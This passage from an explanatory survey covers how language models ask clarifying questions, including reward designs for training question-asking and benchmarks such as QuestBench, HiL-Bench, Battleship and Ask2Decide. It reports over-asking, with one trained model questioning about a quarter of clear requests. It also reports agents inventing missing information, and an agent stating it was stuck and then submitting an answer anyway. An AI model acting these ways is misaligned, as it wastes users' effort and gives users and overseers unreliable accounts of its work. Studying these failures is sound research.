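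The differences in answer scores are less certain than the differences in how often the model asked. The researchers trained each version only once. When they changed the reward for when to ask from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 70, below the score without that reward. A setting between two others would normally give a result between theirs. Chance may therefore account for several points, about as much as each reward appears to add. The scores after asking also cover different requests in each row, because each version chose when to ask. The rise in how often the model asked, from 17% to 87%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

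### Needless questions

CIGAsk's model asked questions about 26% of clear requests. Most requests are clear, so at these rates three out of five of its questions would be needless. In 1,000 requests, it would ask roughly 140 questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones.

The reward for when to ask probably contributes to this. If the model assigns probability p to a request being ambiguous, asking has an expected reward of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), and staying silent has one of −0.3p. Asking is better whenever p is above one third, so this reward favors asking about many requests that are more likely clear than ambiguous. If staying silent on a clear request also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half. This calculation leaves out the other rewards, and GRPO's rescaling within each group may change the threshold.

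These rewards don't always lead to over-asking, however. When Li, Wu and Meng applied the same method to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, it asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. That would mean about 130 useful questions and 26 needless ones per 1,000 requests. The Qwen model also asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, seeking clarification on 6% and 9% of them. Some of its requests for clarification were reasonable, such as asking which year a user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

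The penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear request discourages needless questions, but it is the same whether a wrong answer would be trivial or disastrous. An ideal agent would compare the value of the reply with the user's trouble in giving it. None of these methods estimates that trouble for a particular user, and IGPO and InfoPO don't penalize questions at all.

### Should a model score its own questions?

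To test whether freezing the judge matters, Li, Wu and Meng repeated the training with the current version of the agent as its own judge. The answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the share of ambiguous requests the agent asked about fell from 87% to 23%. Training without the question score gave a higher answer score, 74.4. They attribute the drop to the judge's standard shifting whenever the agent changes, so that the same question can earn a different score later in training.

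A changing judge is not always harmful. IGPO and InfoPO have the model score itself, while ECA keeps its judge fixed as it scores a batch of attempts, then updates it to match the agent. All three improved on GRPO. A changing judge may do less harm when the agent searches than when it asks clarifying questions, since a retrieved page often states the answer outright. But the CIGAsk comparison rests on a single run of each version, so bad luck could explain part of its large effect. A frozen judge, however, never gets better at understanding replies, so if it can't recognize why a reply matters, the agent gets no credit for a question that a better judge would reward.

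### Known answers and simulated users

All four main methods need tasks whose results a program can check. Most need more than that.

| Method | What earns a question credit | What else the training needs |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | The reply eliminates candidates | A full list of candidates and reliable replies |
| IGPO | The model being trained finds the right answer more probable | The right answers |
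| InfoPO | The reply changes the next action | Nothing more |
| CIGAsk | A frozen model finds the right answer more probable | The right answers, and labels for ambiguous requests |

Factual test questions come with right answers, but a request to plan a wedding doesn't. Wang, Dai and colleagues name this as the main limitation of IGPO. Ambiguity labels are even rarer and depend on their annotators' judgement. Li, Wu and Meng suggest replacing these labels with an estimate based on how much a model's answers to the same request differ in meaning, but they have not tested this. *IG-Search* (2026) uses the more common method of scoring every search with the known answer, which avoids the need to label steps by hand or train a separate reward model.

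ECHO, InfoPO and CIGAsk also learn from replies written by language models, and poor replies can distort the scores. When an open 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o as CIGAsk's simulated user, the agent's answer score barely changed, at 78.3. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell to 67.7 and the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a hand check of eight conversations, the 7-billion-parameter user gave replies consistent with its intention in all eight, while the smaller one did so in only one. In one case, the agent asked which period the user meant, and the simulated user replied "Fiscal Year 2019", although its intention was to compare the first two quarters. Sensible questions then earned little or no reward, so the agent learned to ask less.

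Real users may also give unreliable replies, and they differ from simulated users in other ways. An agent trained with a simulated user that is cooperative and always has clear preferences may therefore have learned to overestimate how useful it is to ask questions.

### Information gain at run time

Some methods leave the language model unchanged and calculate information gain while it is in use. BED-LLM, which Nath and colleagues cite as an example, uses the model's own predictions to find the question with the highest expected information gain. Uncertainty of Thoughts (2024) also simulates later questions and replies before it chooses a question. Neither needs known answers, ambiguity labels or simulated users for training.

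The drawback is that choosing each question this way takes a lot of computation. Suppose a model considers 10 yes-or-no questions and 20 possible hidden states. To calculate the gains, it has to predict the reply to every question in every state, which takes 200 predictions. Looking one question further ahead takes another 2,000, because each first question has 10 possible follow-ups to consider in all 20 states. The model must then repeat the work with its new belief after every reply. A trained model just writes its next question, but it has to be trained first. ECHO's training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and reinforcement learning for CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter model took about 22 hours on eight. Training therefore takes less computation overall for a system that will ask many similar questions, while run-time calculation makes more sense for rare or unfamiliar problems.

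It is harder to say which is more accurate, because the trials of ECHO, IGPO, InfoPO and CIGAsk included various prompts and training methods but not BED-LLM or Uncertainty of Thoughts. In the closest comparison, the imitation experiments described earlier, the Bayesian teacher calculated information gain at run time and did better than its trained student on all three puzzles. But that teacher had a purpose-built model of each puzzle. A method that relies on a language model's own predictions inherits any errors in them, and Nath and colleagues note that a language model's beliefs are hard to inspect.

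A simpler run-time rule controls only when the agent asks. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid without falling into holes, and let it consult an unchanged language model when its uncertainty passed a threshold. They measured uncertainty by running the agent's network 100 times with random parts switched off, then adding how much the runs disagreed to how undecided each run was. Including indecision can trigger needless questions, because an agent with two equally good routes is undecided even though either would do.

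Advice from a language model did not reliably help the agent on new maps of the same size as those in training. On the largest maps, consulting a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the agent's success rate from 79% to 71%. On maps of a different size from those in training, a language model's help raised the reward to as much as 0.95 out of 1. How unsure the agent should be before asking depended on the model. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the agent did best if it asked only when it was very unsure, because their advice was often wrong. With a 72-billion-parameter model, it could ask at nearly every step.

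## How well do current language models gather information?

The models in the previous section learned to ask questions in one kind of task. Researchers have also tested general-purpose language models on games, puzzles, planning tasks and medical cases. To gather information well, a model must notice that something is missing, choose a query that would supply it, use the reply, and stop once it knows enough.

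A score for final answers can't separate these abilities, and sometimes reflects none of them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MediQ, an interactive medical test on which a 30-billion-parameter model got about 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening description, without asking any questions. More informative tests measure one ability while holding others fixed.

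### Noticing that something is missing

"Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" Nobody can answer without knowing how many she started with. For *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) collected thousands of problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. To test whether models notice when a fact is missing, they mixed these with complete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when they couldn't determine the answer. In puzzles about stacking blocks, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but without instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking replied "not sure" only 1.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6% and GPT-4o 0.7%.

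Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Huang and colleagues tested later ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems with up to four missing facts. The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. In logic puzzles that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. The researchers asked the models directly how many facts were missing, which strongly hinted that some were.

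Models do worse when they have to notice missing information without being prompted. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) examined tasks that agents could not complete as stated. It reports that models, including GPT-5, handled contradictions in their instructions far better than missing information, which they often made up.

*HiL-Bench*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, tested whether coding agents notice when they need more information. The agents were given programming and database tasks with incomplete or ambiguous specifications, and many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. The agents could use a tool to request clarification whenever they chose. According to Scale AI, the company behind the test, the best success rates were 38% on database queries and 12% on software engineering.

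The company also analysed over 3,600 failures and found that model families failed differently. GPT models tended to build on a wrong assumption without detecting that information was missing. Claude often detected the missing information, and in 45% of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini's questions were more frequent, but too vague to get the information it needed. So a low score on this test doesn't always mean the model failed to notice that information was missing.

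### Choosing the query

In QuestBench, the ability to notice that a problem lacked information correlated only weakly with the ability to identify what was missing (about 0.1 in the logic and planning problems and just under 0.3 in mathematics). The main part of the test measures only the second ability. It gives the model a list of possible questions, and the model has to pick one whose answer would settle the problem. For example, a logic puzzle might give rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and ask whether Alice is pleasant. The model has to work out which other property of Alice it needs to know about to answer.

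| | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Mechanical search, ten steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

Weak logical reasoning doesn't explain the low logic scores. When Li, Kim and Wang counted only the puzzles that a model could solve when given the missing fact, logic scores rose by at most 1.1 points. Choosing a question may be harder than solving a complete puzzle because it requires working backwards from the goal and checking what each unknown fact would imply, rather than only applying the rules to known facts.

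Huang and colleagues had to write harder mathematics problems because recent models reliably solved the earlier ones, even with several quantities missing. On the logic problems, the models still struggled to name the smallest set of facts they needed when two or more were missing, and telling them how many helped only slightly. The same models answered correctly when given all the facts, so their difficulty was again in choosing what to ask.

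Asking one question at a time worked better than sending the same number of questions in one batch. A poor first question did little harm if the model asked a useful one next. In medical problems based on diagnostic guidelines, however, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got every fact it needed.

Questions in free language are harder to grade, but a board game makes it possible. In Collaborative Battleship, which Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted from the classic game, a captain hunts for hidden ships on a board of 8 by 8 squares. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or puts a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the ships. The limits are 40 shots and 15 questions. To measure what a question is worth, a program translates it into code and runs it on many sampled boards that fit the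 evidence so far. If the answer is yes on a share p of the boards and the partner errs with probability ε, the expected information gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. The study set ε to 0.1, so even a perfect question yields only 0.531 bits.

Across 126 games, 42 people gained an average of 0.351 bits of information per question. Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model from 2025, wasted 18.5% of its questions by asking about things the evidence had already settled, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. When the model proposed up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain, wasted questions fell to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o, and the average gain reached as much as 94.2% of the maximum.

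### Using the reply

Better questions hardly helped the two weaker models win. Grand and colleagues scored each captain from 0 to 1 for hitting ships without wasting shots, and choosing better questions raised these models' scores by less than 0.03. The models learned more about the board but couldn't use this information to choose good shots. Similarly, the student that copied a Bayesian teacher's questions about films went on to recommend the wrong film.

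The researchers therefore had the program also choose the shots and decide when to ask and when to fire. It fired at the square that contained a ship on the largest share of the sampled boards.

| Captain | Model alone | With all three Bayesian additions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | Not tested |

GPT-5 matched or exceeded average human play on its own and gained little from the program's questions or shots. With all the additions, Llama 4 Scout beat people in 82% of comparisons, up from 8%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67%, up from none, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The program did most of the calculation, though, so Llama 4 Scout's results show what a language model can do with a Bayesian assistant more than what it can do alone.

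Giving every model the same replies isolates more directly how well each one uses them. Huang and colleagues showed models the same finished games of 20 Questions and found that the models differed in how well they could name the hidden object. When models played the game themselves, they quickly narrowed the object down to a broad category but often stalled once only a few similar candidates remained.

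An agent can also disregard what it has just seen. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an agent in the household simulation ALFWorld that sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still has to find a knife, and continues searching. They attribute this to *belief inertia*, in which an agent keeps its earlier expectation despite contrary evidence. Their trained agents were small Qwen models with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters.

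To see how it happens, they collected 100 cases and added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact to the agent's history h at three points. They compared the scores ℓ that the network gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, then subtracted the same difference for the question with no history, to remove any general leaning towards one answer:

belief = [ℓ_yes(h) − ℓ_no(h)] − [ℓ_yes(no history) − ℓ_no(no history)]

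Before choosing the action that revealed the fact, the agents favored neither the true answer nor the false one. After choosing the action but before seeing its result, they strongly expected the false answer. The result moved their belief slightly towards the truth, but on average they still believed the false answer.

When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the history, the agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded much more often. Wang, Leong and colleagues conclude that the agents could reason well enough and had only failed to update their beliefs. The experiment supports this, but the description may have contained other useful facts besides the one the agents had overlooked. The 100 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose cases that had it. They report separately that this kind of neglect was a predominant fault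 in failed ALFWorld runs.

Their remedy makes the agent write down what it expected, compare this with what it saw, and rewrite its summary of the situation. With this procedure, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO rose from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, and from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only written instructions to follow the procedure, improved from 47.6% to 49.8% on ALFWorld. When told to reflect several times instead, it used more words and scored 46.3%, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the benefit. The smaller gain might mean that large models have less belief inertia, or only that instructions work less well than training.

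### Knowing when to stop

In Battleship, GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. Llama 4 Scout tended to use all 15 at the start, before any shots had shown where further information would help. The program's rule for when to ask looks one step ahead. It estimates the chance of a hit if the captain fires now, and the chance on the next turn if the captain first asks the best available question. It asks only if

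0.95 × chance of a hit after asking > chance of a hit now

where the factor of 0.95 slightly favours acting sooner. With this rule, the weaker models spread their questions over the game, as people did.

In medical diagnosis, models more often make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reveals the facts of a case step by step, so the model chooses when to answer but not what to ask. Some models gave a diagnosis before they had received any clinical information. Early answering was much rarer in GPT-5-mini (5.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.7%). Holding back the diagnostic question until the end restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models could use the evidence if they waited for it.

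A model that has to choose its own questions may stop early because it can't think of another useful one. Huang and colleagues checked whether the facts a model had collected determined the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. By this measure, models often stopped too soon, and more of them failed as the number of missing facts grew.

### Asking a person who knows

Planning for a real organisation requires all four abilities at once. In Ask2Decide, the set of 43 planning tasks from November 2026 described at the start, an operator knows several facts that are missing from the agent's records. The agent is told that its first plan will count and that it should ask before planning, which is a strong hint that something is missing.

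Tang and colleagues measure what each hidden fact is worth to the decision. They consider an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds and has to choose a plan x that is as safe as possible either way. The value of the fact is the loss that this plan may still suffer:

Δ = minₓ max { loss of x if the fact doesn't hold, loss of x if it does }

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. Unlike the value of information, Δ can be calculated without probabilities, because it depends only on the worse of the two cases.

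In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. That fact has a Δ of 0.353. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without it, so its Δ is 0. The researchers call such a fact a *twin*, and it corresponds to the doctor's strain test.

The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 is worth only 0.007 to an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. A rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes is worth nothing to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 to one that knows everything else. An agent that judges each question separately could therefore miss the rule, as it could miss the two blood markers.

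An agent that understands its plan should find the relevant facts much more often than their twins.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Relevant facts found | Twins found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three found relevant facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, but with only 43 tasks even this difference is uncertain. On 17 larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but found 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so its additional questions did not favor the relevant facts. Three of the four are "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to faster and cheaper versions, so larger models might do better.

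GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start, so nearly all of its loss came from missing information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on the larger problems even with every fact, so it also had trouble solving them.

The rules make asking harder than it would be in an office. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "Any other constraints?" yields no information, although a real dispatcher would probably answer it. Without this rule, an agent could get every fact with one question, and the test would measure little. But because of the rule, the same agents would fail less often with a helpful colleague than the share of impossible plans suggests.

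*Hx2Dx* (2026) makes a similar comparison in medicine, using 1,000 cases based on reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model either sees the whole case before making a diagnosis or has to request the history, examinations and tests. This paper, too, finds that current models are limited mainly by how they gather information, and less by how they reason about it.

### Games and open requests

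GPT-5, a model from 2025, played Battleship at least as well as the average person, but the newer GPT-6.1 Sol failed to produce a workable first plan on most of the Ask2Decide tasks. One reason for the difference is that the captain in Battleship knows that the only unknowns are the ships' positions, and a program can generate possible boards and calculate the value of any question. A request for a delivery plan doesn't specify what is unknown, so the agent has to think of the possibility that a road may be closed or a nurse's certificate may have lapsed before it can ask about either.

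Mistakes can also matter more in the planning test. A captain who wastes a question has up to 14 others and can still win, but a planner who misses one fact may produce a route that nobody can drive, which counts as a total loss. And GPT-5 only had to match people whose questions yielded about two thirds of the possible information, whereas Tang and colleagues compare each plan with the best possible plan.

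A problem can be hard even when all the possibilities are listed. QuestBench's logic puzzles name every unknown property, but the best model still chose the wrong question half the time. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of models on cooperative games in which each player had private information. The pairs often did no better by talking than when one model summarised what it knew and the other acted immediately on the summary. People achieved similar results with fewer words.

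When a request is open, the user may also be mistaken about what they need. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes someone who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm, so an assistant that asks about the frosting will miss it.

An agent may also ask the wrong source. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a test by Tencent and Tsinghua University in which search agents received ambiguous questions and could ask the user to clarify. Repeated searching often worked worse than guessing, presumably because the user's meaning could not be found on any web page.

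### What simulated users hide

Having people answer every question in these tests would be slow and expensive, so a language model usually plays the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, uses Claude Sonnet 5 for this. In one example, the user asks the assistant to repay a friend for concert tickets. When the assistant asks which friend, the simulated user replies with only the full name, as its instructions require. A real user might give only a first name, misremember the amount, or mention something else that matters.

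Tang and colleagues measured the difference by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. They compared these people with an ordinary simulated operator and one calibrated on the human sessions.

| | People | Ordinary simulation | Calibrated simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
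| Average characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Final plans that were the best possible | 82% | 83% | 77% |

After a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, while the ordinary simulation nearly always explained why. An agent that relies on such explanations can correct its plan without asking a good question. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task, but feedback on its rejected plans reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62, even with the calibrated operator.

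The ordinary simulation did not make every part of the task easier. The agent's first plan was impossible in 48.5% of runs with the simulation and 32.9% of runs with people. The final plans failed at similar rates, 6.1% and 7.6%, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed both differences.

Even the human sessions were more controlled than real work. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, so the researchers gave them notes listing the hidden facts, a check of each plan and optional hints about which note a question concerned. A real dispatcher may forget a fact, or not realise that it matters until the plan goes wrong. The participants also dealt with only one agent, and might have responded differently to one that asked better or worse questions.

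A language model in the user's role can also give wrong answers. When Grand and colleagues had models answer questions people had asked in Battleship, GPT-4o was right on 72.8% of simple questions and 60.4% of those that depended on context, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" People were right on about 92% of both kinds. A captain who asks excellent questions could still lose because of an unreliable partner, and a score based on final results would then understate the captain's skill. To avoid this, the researchers used GPT-5 as the partner in every game and had it work out its answers by writing code.

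Some conclusions hold regardless of the choice of simulated user. On 24 of the Ask2Decide tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was impossible 14 times with the ordinary operator and 16 times with the calibrated one. When either operator stated all the facts in its first message, one or two first plans failed.
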